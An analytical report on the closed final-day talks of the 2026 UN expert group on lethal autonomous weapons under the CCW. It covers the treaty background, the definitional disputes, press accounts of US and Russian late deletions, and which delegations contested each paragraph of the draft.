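# The closed final-day talks of the 2026 UN expert group on autonomous weapons

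## The convention, the expert group and the text it had to finish

On 4 September 2026, the last day of a three-year mandate, government delegations in Geneva rewrote a draft text on autonomous weapons in closed talks and adopted it by consensus that night. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening provisions that had wide support. The Chair called the text a monumental result. No public record of the closed talks has come to light that would establish how the text reached its final form.

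### The convention and who belongs to it

The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that states adopted on 10 October 1980 and that entered into force in 1983. According to *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, an overview by the UN disarmament office (UNODA), the treaty's purpose is to ban or restrict specific weapons that cause combatants unnecessary suffering or affect civilians indiscriminately.

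The treaty itself consists of general provisions, such as how a state joins, and almost all its rules on weapons are in five annexed protocols. Protocol I bans weapons that injure people with fragments X-rays cannot detect. Amended Protocol II covers mines and booby traps, Protocol III incendiary weapons, and Protocol V unexploded ordnance left behind by war. Protocol IV, from 1995, bans lasers designed to blind people permanently. It is probably the closest precedent for autonomous weapons, because states agreed to it before anyone had used such lasers.

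States accept each protocol separately. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, updated in March 2025, lists 128 parties to the convention. Protocol I binds 121 of them, the protocol on blinding lasers 111, and the one on unexploded ordnance 99. A state that disliked a future protocol on autonomous weapons could therefore decline to join it.

Any party may propose a new protocol under Article 8 of the convention. According to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), the UN Secretary-General then asks all parties for their views, and if a majority (65 or more) agrees, a negotiating conference open to every state must follow. But the parties usually start negotiations by agreeing to them at one of their own meetings, where they work by consensus.

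The parties to the convention (officially "High Contracting Parties") include the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel, Türkiye and Ukraine. Iran, North Korea and Indonesia are among the states that have not joined. Egypt, Nigeria, Sudan and Viet Nam signed in the early 1980s but never ratified it.

Only parties take decisions, but the expert group that handled autonomous weapons was also open to non-party states, international organisations and non-governmental organisations. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, calls all of these "observers", the CCW's own term. Observers can also submit working papers. The group's UNODA meeting page for 2026 lists papers from Egypt and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), neither of which is a party.

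Their access is still limited. At the opening session on 31 August, Russia accepted the rules of procedure only on the understanding that non-governmental bodies would not "politicise" the work or accuse states, and warned that its agreement would lapse if they did. The machine-made transcript of that session, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), also shows the Chair, the Dutch disarmament ambassador Robert in den Bosch, describing informal consultations held in addition to the webcast meetings. These were negotiating meetings with no webcast or official record. In June he had held two for the parties and a separate one for observers.

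### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon is one that, once someone has activated it, can identify, select and engage a target without further human intervention. For example, an artillery unit might launch a drone over a stretch of enemy-held road with the instruction to find and destroy tanks. The drone compares what its camera sees with stored patterns, selects a vehicle and dives into it without anyone confirming the choice. If a soldier watching the video feed picks out the tank and the drone only steers itself there, the weapon is not autonomous in this sense, because the soldier selected the target.

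The definition that the group adopted in paragraph 25 of its final report is similar but longer. As quoted in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an analysis by the legal scholar Aurel Sari for EJIL: Talk!, it covers a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by the operator and with loss of life as the result.

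Shortly before the adoption, in den Bosch explained for the record how he understood these words, according to the United Nations transcript. He said the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A drone told to look for "tanks" falls within it because the drone chooses its own targets from that class. He treated differently the case in which the people planning the attack have themselves determined a specific group of targets, such as one particular formation, which implies that a weapon limited to such a group falls outside the definition.

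Sari is not convinced that the boundary is this firm. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a vehicle, software elsewhere may classify it, and a launcher in a third place may fire, with the roles changing from one attack to the next. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". The Chair held that the new phrase, "operating together", means the same, but Sari doubts it. He argues that, on a literal reading, equipment that is not a weapon could count as part of an autonomous weapon because it *may* feed data into an attack.

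The vagueness also makes it unclear whether such weapons already exist. Stop Killer Robots maintains that armies are now deploying them, for example in Ukraine. In the Reuters report *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, Le Poidevin (2026) refers more cautiously to semi-autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a person approved a given strike, so the same drone can be called autonomous or semi-autonomous.

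### The rules of war at issue

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, limits whom and what a fighting party may attack, and by what means. Le Poidevin reports that states agree it applies to autonomous weapons but disagreed in Geneva over what to add. Four of the law's rules come up repeatedly.

*Distinction* requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only the combatants and military objectives. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. *Precautions in attack* require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that spare civilians, and to call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful.

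All three depend on somebody making a judgement about a particular attack. The commander who sends the drone over the road makes that judgement at launch, without knowing which vehicle it will strike, when, or who will be nearby. This may not matter much if the road is empty of civilians and the flight lasts ten minutes, but it matters a great deal if the drone flies over a town for several hours. Much of the drafting therefore concerned limits on the duration and area of an operation, and the degree of human control.

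The fourth rule applies long before any attack. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges parties to carry out a *legal review* of a new weapon to determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. For a weapon that selects its own targets, the review depends on foreseeing how the weapon will behave. Sari's point about loose definitions matters in practice here, because a sensor that counts as part of a weapon might also need a review. Not every CCW party has this treaty obligation. Türkiye, for example, has not joined Additional Protocol I, and stated on the final day that it would conduct reviews only in accordance with its own obligations.

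Governments draw opposite conclusions from these rules. According to Le Poidevin, the United States holds that humanitarian law already provides a framework for the conduct of warfare, so something like guidelines would be enough. Russia, India and Türkiye lean the same way. The ICRC (2026) wants a binding instrument that would go further than anything in the group's draft by prohibiting autonomous weapons designed or used to target human beings directly.

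### Ten years of meetings and one mandate

The CCW parties took up the subject in 2013, when they agreed to convene an informal meeting of experts. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, they held three such meetings, one a year from 2014 to 2016, and at the end of 2016 set up a standing body, the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems. Despite its name, the group consists of state delegations, which bring lawyers, soldiers and engineers but speak for their governments.

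The group's first substantial product was a list of guiding principles, most of them from 2018. In 2019 the group added an eleventh, on the interaction between humans and machines, and the parties endorsed the list. According to the principles, humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons and humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. The principles leave open whether new rules should follow. The group had listed four options on that question in 2018: a binding treaty, a political declaration, further discussion of how existing law applies, and no further legal measures. It could not choose between them, then or later. The 2020 round ended without a substantive report, and in 2021 the delegations could not agree on how to record their deliberations. Delegations in 2026 knew from this experience that three years of work could end without a result.

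In 2023 the parties gave the group a new mandate to formulate, "by consensus", "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". When the last session opened, in den Bosch described this task as "nothing less, but also nothing more." In diplomatic language, an instrument is any agreed document, from a treaty to a political declaration, and the elements are the substantive paragraphs that might go into it. The words "without prejudging its nature" allowed governments that wanted a treaty and those that opposed one to work on the same paragraphs.

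Consensus in the CCW means that the chair declares a text adopted without a vote because no party has formally objected. Parties that dislike a text can let it pass and add a statement of how they interpret it. Any one of the 128 parties can therefore hold up a text that all the others would accept.

### Thirty days and a rolling text

The group had 30 days of formal meetings for this, in two five-day sessions each year from 2024 to 2026. In den Bosch chaired all of them. At the second session of 2024 he introduced a *rolling text*, a working draft that he revised after each round of comments. He later told the parties that it was a synthesis of states' own proposals and had helped move delegations from political positioning to legal, military and technical detail, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

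The December 2025 version of the *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025; LAWS is the UN's abbreviation for these weapons) covers a definition, prohibitions, measures of human control, legal reviews and testing, and accountability in a few pages. It opens with a warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". Any party could therefore reopen a paragraph on the last evening, even one that no delegation had contested for a year.

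By then many governments were ready to stop drafting and start negotiating. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly called on the CCW parties to work towards completing the elements "with a view to future negotiations". By the end of the final session Human Rights Watch counted 76 supporters of negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. Under the consensus rule, that majority could not decide the matter. Stop Killer Robots cites a larger figure of 130 countries, which counts support for a binding instrument in general, including from states outside the CCW.

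The final report, which contains these elements, does not bind anyone. According to the United Nations transcript for the Thursday of the last week, France reminded its colleagues that the text was not a treaty and that the group had no mandate to negotiate one, and Portugal took this as a reason for flexibility. The report was to go to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, the five-yearly meeting where the parties examine how the convention is working, in Geneva on 16–20 November 2026. It recommends that the conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue.

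Delegations fought over single words in a document without legal force partly because it could shape a later treaty. Before the session, the ICRC had urged the group to send the complete set of elements to the Review Conference as a possible basis for treaty negotiations in 2027. Anything in the report would enter such negotiations as language that all parties had once accepted, while supporters of a deleted provision would have to win it back. Türkiye declared that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument, and that its acceptance of the wording was no admission that the rules were already customary law. Customary law can bind states regardless of the treaties they have joined, so even a government that never intends to sign a protocol has a reason to care about the wording of a preparatory report. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*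 (Ziegler, 2026) notes that the November conference could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Delegations could not count on that outcome on 4 September.

UNODA's meeting page lists "no formal session" for that Friday morning. In den Bosch reconvened the group in the afternoon, explained paragraph 25 and gave Türkiye the floor. He then proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic device that lets a meeting run past its deadline while officially staying on the same day, and asked the parties to return at half past seven to finalise and adopt the report. This probably explains why the Chair dates the adoption to 4 September, while Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th. Most of the day's bargaining took place away from the cameras. InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026), citing the Washington Post, reports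 that this included some fifteen hours of American and Russian amendments.

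## What the press reported about the final day

The fifteen-hour figure comes from a Washington Post article published on 26 September 2026, three weeks after the group adopted its report. News outlets in several countries summarised the article within a day, but their summaries add no independent evidence because they all repeat the same reporting. Reuters had its own diplomatic sources, and it published while the delegations were still negotiating and the outcome was unknown.

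### The Washington Post's account

The fullest summary is *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), by the Indian news agency IANS. According to IANS, diplomats from the two countries worked on changes to the text for almost 15 hours on the last day of the session. The newspaper relied on three people with knowledge of the closed talks and on documents its reporters had seen. By then, the UN's cameras were off and civil society observers had left the room when asked.

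The Post reported that the two delegations removed wording that would have required autonomous weapons to operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner. They also removed a provision on ethical considerations in the use of such weapons, and another under which humans would have reviewed AI-identified military targets before an attack.

The summaries probably describe the provision on reviewing targets more broadly than its drafters meant it. Under the group's definition, an autonomous weapon engages targets without further intervention by its operator, so requiring a person to approve every target would come close to banning such weapons. Human Rights Watch published a longer list than the Post's of what the text lost. It also includes predictability, reliability and ethics, but has no item on reviewing targets.

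The Ukrainian outlet NV quotes the Post article at some length in *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). According to the Post, the United States and Russia each had an "army of about 10 lawyers", nearly twice the "diplomatic presence" of other delegations. The Post wrote that the changes came so quickly that they left the smaller delegations "dizzied". Verity Coyle, who works on arms at Human Rights Watch, said that State Department diplomats, Pentagon representatives and lawyers led the American team.

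Numbers would matter here because a delegation with ten lawyers can divide up the paragraphs and check each new phrase against its government's position. A delegation of five has to do the same work while also following the discussion and consulting its capital, possibly at midnight.

Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, also relays the Post's reporting on the Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons. Several provisions of the 2023 version resemble those that disappeared from the UN text, including one on human judgement. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, but it had not appeared by late September. American negotiators may have been unwilling to accept provisions in Geneva that their own government was about to rewrite, although Tan cites nobody who says so.

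The State Department, the Russian Foreign Ministry and the United Nations did not respond to the Post's requests for comment, so the paper's account does not include either government's version of the night.

### What Reuters heard while the talks were under way

Le Poidevin's Reuters report is dated 4 September and was online at an American defence outlet by 17:27 Geneva time. Two diplomatic sources said that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions to a draft that a majority of countries supported. One diplomat feared that time might run out and that key provisions discussed over several years could be dropped. This is valuable evidence because the diplomat spoke before the outcome was known and could not have fitted the story to it.

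Reuters says less than the Post about the content of the dispute. One source told Reuters that the word "lethality" and a section on human judgement and control were still under debate. Le Poidevin's report does not mention predictability, reliability, ethical considerations, the lawyers or the length of the session. Reuters supports the Post's central claim, that the two governments sought late deletions, but neither confirms nor contradicts most of the detail.

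Reuters also reported, citing two diplomats, that Washington had made formal diplomatic approaches to at least six countries, asking them to back its position on the draft. Such an approach, usually called a démarche, is a request that one government's diplomats present to another government, often at its foreign ministry. Reuters does not name the six countries or say when the approaches took place, and the summaries of the Post's report do not mention them.

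One of the diplomats took Washington's approaches to other capitals as a sign that it was trying to reach consensus. That reading is plausible, because a single party's objection would have been enough to stop the report, and a government that only wanted to stop it would not have needed allies. Lobbying makes more sense if Washington wanted the group to adopt a text on American terms. But the approaches would also have been useful preparation for a refusal, since a government suffers less political damage when others object with it.

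A senior diplomat told Reuters that the American position had hardened over the previous six months. If that is right, the last-day amendments were part of a policy that had been developing since about March, not improvised under time pressure. But the claim comes from one unnamed source. The Russian mission in Geneva did not comment to Reuters, and the American mission did not immediately respond.

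### The timetable, and whether fifteen hours fits

The closed bargaining began before Friday. On Thursday morning, In den Bosch circulated the 3 September draft and told delegations they had a day and a half left, according to the United Nations transcript. He then reserved paragraphs 34 to 37, which many delegations regarded as a package, for an "informal setting" that night. Delegations had already discussed part of the package on Wednesday evening.

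The delegations had no formal session on Friday morning. They probably met informally in the main hall, although no source describes such a meeting. The text was still unfinished, and a United Nations room booking, *2026 Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on emerging technologies* (2026), reserves the hall for the group from 10:00.

Two smaller rooms were also available later in the day. The United Nations' *GGE on LAWS* (2026) is a booking for Room XV from 13:00, with the number 40, apparently the seat count. Another United Nations booking gives the group a room called Concordia from 13:45 to 18:00. Neither listing indicates who used the room or for what. Forty seats are too few for 128 parties, so any negotiation in Room XV included only some of them, but a regional group may just as well have met there to agree on a common position.

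The afternoon's public session ended when the Chair stopped the clock and asked the parties to return at 7:30 p.m. UNODA's meeting page lists no separate recording for the evening. The meeting ended in the early hours of Saturday, but Human Rights Watch gives no exact time.

The fifteen hours must have started before the evening. Counted from 19:30, they would end at 10:30 on Saturday morning, too late to be called the early hours. Counted from 10:00 on Friday, when the booking of the main hall began, they would end at 01:00, which fits Human Rights Watch's account well. If the talks ended later than that, the count would start closer to noon.

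The 15-hour figure thus fits if it means the length of the whole working day. This is an inference from bookings and approximate times, but the wording of the press reports supports it. NV quotes the Post as writing that diplomats hammered away at the document "over the roughly 15 hours", and Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards' from UN*, refers to the final 15 hours of the negotiations. Both phrases suggest a period within which diplomats revised the document.

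The reported fifteen hours included the public session and presumably meals and waiting, so American and Russian diplomats probably did not edit the text without interruption. The Post's sources may also have added Thursday night's consultation to Friday's, in which case not all fifteen hours fell on the final day.

### Negotiating without cameras

The group had worked behind closed doors throughout its mandate, so the session was less exceptional than the detail about cameras and observers suggests. In den Bosch told the parties the following week that he had convened "numerous informal consultations" over the three years, according to the United Nations transcript of that meeting.

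Observers can attend and speak at the group's formal meetings, but the Chair can limit informal consultations to the parties. These consultations have no webcast or record, so delegates can test a compromise, or abandon a position their government has defended for years, without being quoted afterwards. But outsiders see the text only before and after the consultation, not the steps in between. Anything delegations accept there becomes a decision only when the group formally adopts it.

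Varella (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that the group had also held informal consultations without civil society at its previous session in March 2026, on the Tuesday and Thursday evenings. France said on Friday that it was encouraged by the spirit of compromise the night before, according to the United Nations transcript of the closing meeting. For the months before the final session, In den Bosch announced talks with individual governments, joint consultations for the parties, and separate ones for observers. Acheson reports that he had already held an online consultation for observers in January, where he explained his changes to the rolling text.

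The Chair had announced Thursday's informal meeting in public, arguing that it was a better place to settle the package, and Australia and Austria replied that they would continue the discussion there. So nothing the United States or Russia did on 4 September led him to hold that day's talks behind closed doors. No press report claims that either country asked for the cameras to be turned off. Tan's summary makes a narrower claim than the others, that the cameras were off and observers were excluded during one closed meeting, not necessarily for all fifteen hours.

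Several delegations had already raised concerns about working this way. In March, Austria said informal talks were challenging for some delegations and wanted the formal session to recap them. Australia asked the Chair to circulate the topics of each consultation beforehand, so that delegations could consult and perhaps offer compromises. Canada asked for advance notice of what the evening sessions in September would cover. These requests make the Post's description of overwhelmed small delegations easier to believe, because delegations were worried about preparation time six months before that night.

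Pakistan's delegate, who described his delegation as small, gave the most specific warning. He recalled that on the last night of the 2023 session, delegates were still going through the text at one or two in the morning, asking "Can you live with it?" By the end, he said, they had deleted almost everything from the report. He urged the Chair to avoid a repeat.

This recollection also affects how to read the Post's report. If the group lost most of a text in much the same way three years earlier, the deadline and the need for consensus explain part of what happened in 2026, whatever the size of the American and Russian teams. A party that wants less in the text benefits when talks run late, because the others have little time to find a substitute for a paragraph it rejects.

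### Who revised the text

There is good evidence that the United States and Russia pressed for late deletions. Reuters reported this before the adoption, citing two diplomats, and the Post reported it afterwards, citing three people and documents. Both outlets kept their sources anonymous, so some of these people may be the same. Human Rights Watch also blames both governments, but as an observer it was presumably outside the room at the decisive time, so it would have had to rely on delegates' accounts and on comparing the drafts.

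Governments have confirmed part of this on the record. At the meeting the following week, Austria complained of deleted paragraphs and of changes "brought to the table by a few delegations at last minute". Ireland regretted that strong elements of the Chair's June text had been "lost during our final deliberations". Norway said, more mildly, that a number of important measures had not matured in time. None of the three named the delegations responsible or said how many there were. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report carried by The Express Tribune, quotes Stop Killer Robots accusing the United States, Russia "and their allies", so the two may not have been alone.

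Some of the missing text was cut before Friday. Ireland was comparing the final report with the 5 June version, and In den Bosch had removed one contested paragraph before he circulated the draft on Thursday morning. It is unclear from the Post's summaries which documents its reporters compared, so a provision on its list could have been in the June text but wholly or partly removed before the fifteen hours of talks began.

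As far as the summaries show, unnamed people are the only source for other parts of the account, including the fifteen-hour length of the talks, the size of the legal teams and the speed of the edits. The timetable makes the length plausible, and the requests from March make the strain on small delegations plausible, but neither confirms the Post's description of how the Americans and Russians behaved in the room.

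The phrase "US and Russian diplomats revised the text" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the two delegations wrote a common version or that each made its own changes. No published account describes a joint proposal, and their public comments on the Thursday had been separate and had raised different concerns. Reuters lists Russia among the states that support the American preference for something like guidelines, but two governments with similar aims can object to the same paragraphs without coordinating. The sources do not rule out that the delegations talked informally.

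Neither delegation controlled the document. In den Bosch issued the drafts, and a delegation that wanted a change had to propose it and get the others to accept it or at least stop resisting. Reuters's verb "proposed" and Austria's phrase about bringing changes to the table both suggest a negotiation with other parties present. The Post's remark about dizzied delegations makes sense only if those delegations were there to watch the text change.

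The United States and Russia therefore probably each proposed deletions and objected to wording in closed meetings that the other parties could attend. Some of the bargaining may have taken place in smaller groups, and the Chair probably put the results into the text. "Revised" fairly summarizes the two delegations' effect, but it leaves out the Chair and the many governments that disliked the changes but did not block them.

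## What delegations said in the public sessions before the doors closed

Readers need to know where the text stood before the closed talks to judge what those talks changed. Much of the debate from Monday 31 August to Thursday 3 September took place on camera, and the UN has put transcripts online. The transcripts are machine-made and are not official records. They sometimes omit the letter of a sub-paragraph, so it can be unclear exactly which provision a speaker meant, but the governments' positions are usually clear.

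### Monday to Wednesday: defending and attacking the July draft

The Chair opened the week by telling delegations that they had the room for only 30 more hours. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript of that session, he skipped the usual general exchange of views and began with a set of "additional suggestions", which were possible changes to the July draft. He had circulated them on 11 August and discussed them with the parties three times since. The substantive part of the July draft was the rolling text of 5 June.

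Two groups of states defended the 5 June text. Algeria, speaking for the African parties, called it a sufficient foundation for negotiations and asked that no adjustment weaken its core. Brazil made much the same argument for a second group and read out the names of 41 states, including itself and two observers, Nigeria and Thailand. Automated Decision Research counts 47 countries as supporting Brazil's statement, so some probably joined after Brazil spoke.

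Türkiye had the longest list of complaints. Its delegate said that recommendations were turning into obligations, as "should" became "must" and in one place "shall". She also said that several safeguards were missing, including a sentence stating that human control does not imply constant, direct control. Türkiye wanted a clause saying that the elements create no new rights or obligations. She argued that nothing prevented the group from writing this down, since the Chair had already assured delegations of it.

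The United States focused on the definition in paragraph 25, and wanted it to include the words "with lethal force". France disagreed because humanitarian law does not define lethality. South Africa proposed limiting the definition to weapons that can "positively identify" their targets. The delegations did not settle the lethality question in public.

By Wednesday some governments were asking to delete whole paragraphs. In the United Nations (2026) transcript of that afternoon, Ukraine says it would find it hard to support the deletions other delegations had proposed. Spain thought it was not sensible to request deletions at such a late stage, and Panama agreed. At least some of the demands were therefore made two days before the late deletions that the press later reported on Friday.

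### Why the Chair cut his own text

When In den Bosch presented the 3 September draft, he went through his changes one by one. The most drastic was to remove former paragraph 34, which would have forbidden states to manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that nobody could use in accordance with humanitarian law. Its removal lowered the number of every later paragraph by one.

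According to the United Nations (2026) transcript of the meeting, he could not find a verb for the paragraph. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it implies treaty language. The softer "should" risked weakening obligations that states already have. For example, if a treaty already forbids a government to stockpile a weapon, a later document advising that it "should" not do so makes the duty look optional. He therefore removed the paragraph and said the subject might return in future negotiations.

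On Wednesday Australia had accepted the paragraph on the understanding that a future instrument would contain exceptions for countermeasures, presumably so that armies could acquire a banned weapon to develop defences against it. Ukraine asked whether the group meant an absolute ban, like those in treaties on weapons of mass destruction, or a new standard whose limits were still undefined. South Korea had suggested a different verb, with support from Canada and Japan. Several governments that generally backed the Chair also wanted to change this paragraph.

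Ten states expressed regret or unease about the deletion on Thursday: Austria, Brazil, Belgium, the Philippines, Cuba, New Zealand, Chile, Germany, Ireland and Sri Lanka. Cuba maintained that a majority in the room had supported the paragraph. Germany put on record its view that these issues remained an integral part of future negotiations. But none of the ten made restoring the paragraph a condition for accepting the draft. The Chair made this cut himself on Thursday, so it was not one of the last day's removals.

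The package of new paragraphs 34 to 37 covers human judgement and control and the measures that put them into practice, such as limits on targets and a responsible chain of command. The Chair aligned paragraph 34 with the CCW preamble, which every party has already accepted. He rewrote paragraph 35 after Wednesday evening's informal consultation, described paragraph 36 as a compromise between "all sides of the spectrum", and split one measure in paragraph 37 into two. He kept the package for that evening's informal meeting and asked delegations to set aside the definition because his team was still working on it.

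The afternoon session was the observers' last chance to comment on the package. A representative of the University of Nottingham pointed out that the word "human" no longer stood before "control" in paragraph 35 or before "command and control" in one of the measures (United Nations, 2026). Stop Killer Robots, which would not be present in the evening, feared that governments could now read the measures as a list to choose from. Sri Lanka, a party, objected to the words "as feasible" in paragraph 36. Its delegate warned that an army in an intense battle could claim that human supervision was not feasible. The provisions on human control had thus already been weakened in the Chair's own draft.

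Paragraph 39 asks states to make sure people can understand what an autonomous weapon can do and what its limits are. Sub-paragraph (c) brought together four technical ideas, which the Nottingham representative defined roughly as follows. A weapon is *reliable* if it will probably function correctly, and *predictable* if people can anticipate its behaviour under foreseeable conditions. It is *traceable* if they can reconstruct afterwards what data went in and what the system did, and *explainable* if they can understand why the system did it.

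The Chair acknowledged that some delegations did not accept these as agreed legal terms or interpreted them differently. He kept the provision because it was important to many others, and added wording to clarify it, but the text no longer included "explainable". The day before, Britain had proposed keeping explainability and dropping "traceable", arguing that the two ideas overlap. Human Rights Watch lists explainability among the losses in the final report, and that loss, at least, dates from Thursday morning.

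### Thirty-eight first reactions

The Chair then asked for short first impressions. Thirty-eight states gave one, by a count of the two Thursday transcripts. Thirteen said they could accept the text, or join a consensus on it, as it stood: South Korea, Portugal, France, Canada, Belgium, Denmark, Sweden, Finland, Bulgaria, Chile, Ukraine, Germany and Greece. South Korea's delegate had heard all week that the group was almost there and thought it had now arrived.

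Another 21 were favourable but wanted adjustments or more time, or stopped short of a commitment. Switzerland saw the draft as a "possible landing zone" but also as the minimum it needed, and warned that any further deletion could jeopardise the whole package. Brazil called further dilution "untenable". Belgium accepted the draft but said the group could not erode it any more. Norway thought the Chair had perhaps found the only landing zone available, and that it was razor-thin. These governments favoured the text without enthusiasm. Many had already given up provisions they cared about, and accepted what was left on the condition that others stop cutting.

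The remaining four, Russia, the United States, India and China, all praised the draft but said it needed more work. Russia wanted "further fine-tuning" and time to study the new wording. India found paragraphs 34 to 36 in good shape but not the measures in paragraph 37. China still had unanswered concerns, which it did not specify.

The American delegate judged the draft by three tests borrowed from Switzerland's statement: whether it was legally sound, whether it combined prohibitions with regulation, and whether it was a robust enough basis for the next phase. He thought it did well on the second and third. He called the remaining work a "technical exercise" of stating existing law accurately and making clear where a provision went beyond it. That afternoon, the exercise turned out to cover more than it had seemed to.

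### Who objected to which paragraph

After the general remarks, the Chair took the group through paragraphs 26 to 33 and 38 to 47. Five of these eighteen paragraphs passed without objection. He postponed the other thirteen, usually after a few minutes, because he had no time to settle them. The table lists the main disputes.

| Paragraph and subject | Who asked for what | Who defended the draft |
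|---|---|---|
| 31: ban on using inherently indiscriminate weapons | Russia and India: "must not be used" instead of "It is prohibited in all circumstances to use" | Norway, Switzerland, Cuba, Austria, Panama, Peru |
| 38: legal reviews | United States: drop "must" and the review of modified weapons; Türkiye: drop wording from Additional Protocol I; Russia: delete a sub-paragraph | Panama, Brazil |
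| 39(c): reliable, predictable, traceable | United States and Israel: delete; Türkiye: qualify "predictable" | Pakistan, Ireland, Panama, Austria, Switzerland, Belgium, Peru |
| 44: national measures for accountability | Russia and India: "are encouraged to" instead of "should" | Switzerland, Ireland, Sweden, United Arab Emirates |
| 45: preventing violations | United States: only of a state's own obligations; Türkiye: only on its own territory; Israel: add "appropriate" | No one spoke for the unchanged wording |
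| 46: mechanisms for dealing with incidents | Russia: "are encouraged to" instead of "must"; United States, Britain and South Korea: "need to" | Panama |
| 47: applying the elements at the design stage | Russia: delete; South Korea: replace with language from 2019 | Brazil, Pakistan, Austria, Mexico |

Türkiye, Israel and India also wanted weaker or narrower wording in several places, as did Britain and South Korea in paragraph 46. Their reasons differed. Türkiye did not want the language of Additional Protocol I on legal reviews to apply indirectly to states that, like itself, are not party to the protocol. It had accepted "must" in paragraph 38 only because "as appropriate" came before it, and the new draft had dropped those words. Panama replied that the paragraph already referred to each state's own obligations, which should resolve the problem.

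Russia's changes were often a matter of degree. On paragraph 31, it said it did not want to alter the meaning and only found the language of prohibition unsuitable for a report. The Chair agreed that the difference was largely stylistic. But for Norway and five others, a clear prohibition was half of the "two-tier approach", which would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Norway's delegate conceded that the two versions meant more or less the same thing, but argued that the group had to provide elements for a future instrument and that this one should be worded as a prohibition. The Chair stopped the exchange, fearing he would hear "41 statements" on the point.

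Delegations disagreed over the substance of paragraph 47, which asked states to take the earlier provisions into account when they design and develop a weapon, not only when they use it. Russia considered it redundant. Brazil answered that no other paragraph covered the design phase, when engineers decide whether a weapon will later be able to comply. Pakistan added that if it was redundant, keeping it would do little harm. Russia instead wanted to add a passage from the group's 2019 report to paragraph 32. That passage dealt with considering risks such as civilian casualties, loss of control and terrorists acquiring the weapons. South Korea thought it might replace paragraph 47, which would have given Russia the deletion and the others some language on design.

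The argument over paragraph 39(c) is the most relevant to the later press reports, because it concerns the words "predictable" and "reliable". The United States preferred to delete the sub-paragraph. It was willing to work on the concepts but said they needed quite a bit more time, and only about a day was left. Israel supported deletion because it was unclear what standard the terms set or how they related to humanitarian law. Türkiye would have accepted a qualifier such as "reasonably", since nobody can guarantee absolute predictability in a system that learns.

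Switzerland asked how a commander could estimate the harm to civilians from a weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate. Pakistan did not see how states could hold anyone accountable if they could not trace what the weapon had done. Both arguments are strong, but they support predictability and traceability more than the sub-paragraph itself. On Wednesday a speaker for Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security had noted that much of the substance already appeared elsewhere. Paragraph 32, for instance, prohibited the use of weapons with effects that nobody can anticipate, which amounts to requiring predictability. Only traceability was largely missing, and the speaker proposed adding a sentence on keeping operational logs, which would preserve the substance even if the group could not agree on the terms.

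Russia did not ask to delete 39(c) in that session. Its only proposal on paragraph 39 was a shorter sentence on testing. According to The Washington Post, both delegations removed the wording on predictability and reliability. In Thursday's public record, that demand came from the United States and Israel, though Russia may have supported it in a closed meeting. No one raised the other two provisions on the Post's list, on ethical considerations and on human review of targets, during Thursday's public reading. They may have been part of the package on human control, or a delegation may have objected to them only later.

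The United States and Russia openly disagreed over paragraph 27. An earlier version had stated that humanitarian law applies regardless of the technology used. The Chair deleted those words because, as the United States had pointed out, some rules concern only particular weapons, such as mines or incendiary weapons. Russia wanted the words restored and said it had never heard the American objection before. The American delegate replied that his side had raised it repeatedly, and offered a version limited to attacks. Russia then suggested that the two delegations discuss the disagreement informally, which is the only plan for direct contact between them in Thursday's transcripts.

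Russia usually read out the exact wording it wanted, but the United States often did not. It announced "significant editorial suggestions" for paragraphs 32 and 33 without presenting them. For paragraphs 39 to 41 it wanted a clearer link to compliance with humanitarian law, but when the Chair asked for a brief idea of the wording, the delegate said he would prefer not to do that work at this point. He joked that they were "previewing our late night conversations". Some of the edits that reportedly overwhelmed small delegations on Friday may therefore have been ones the United States had announced on Thursday. Other delegations knew which paragraphs to expect them in, but could not consult their capitals about wording they had not seen.

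Delegations could still settle wording in public. Britain, Switzerland, Belgium and Norway disliked the words "as feasible" in paragraphs 40 and 41, which cover bias in data and people's tendency to trust machines too much, and wanted to return to "as far as possible" or similar wording. The United States disliked that phrase even more and proposed having no qualifier. Britain agreed, and the Chair dropped "feasible". The exchange took a few minutes, but the United States kept its reservation about the purpose of both paragraphs.

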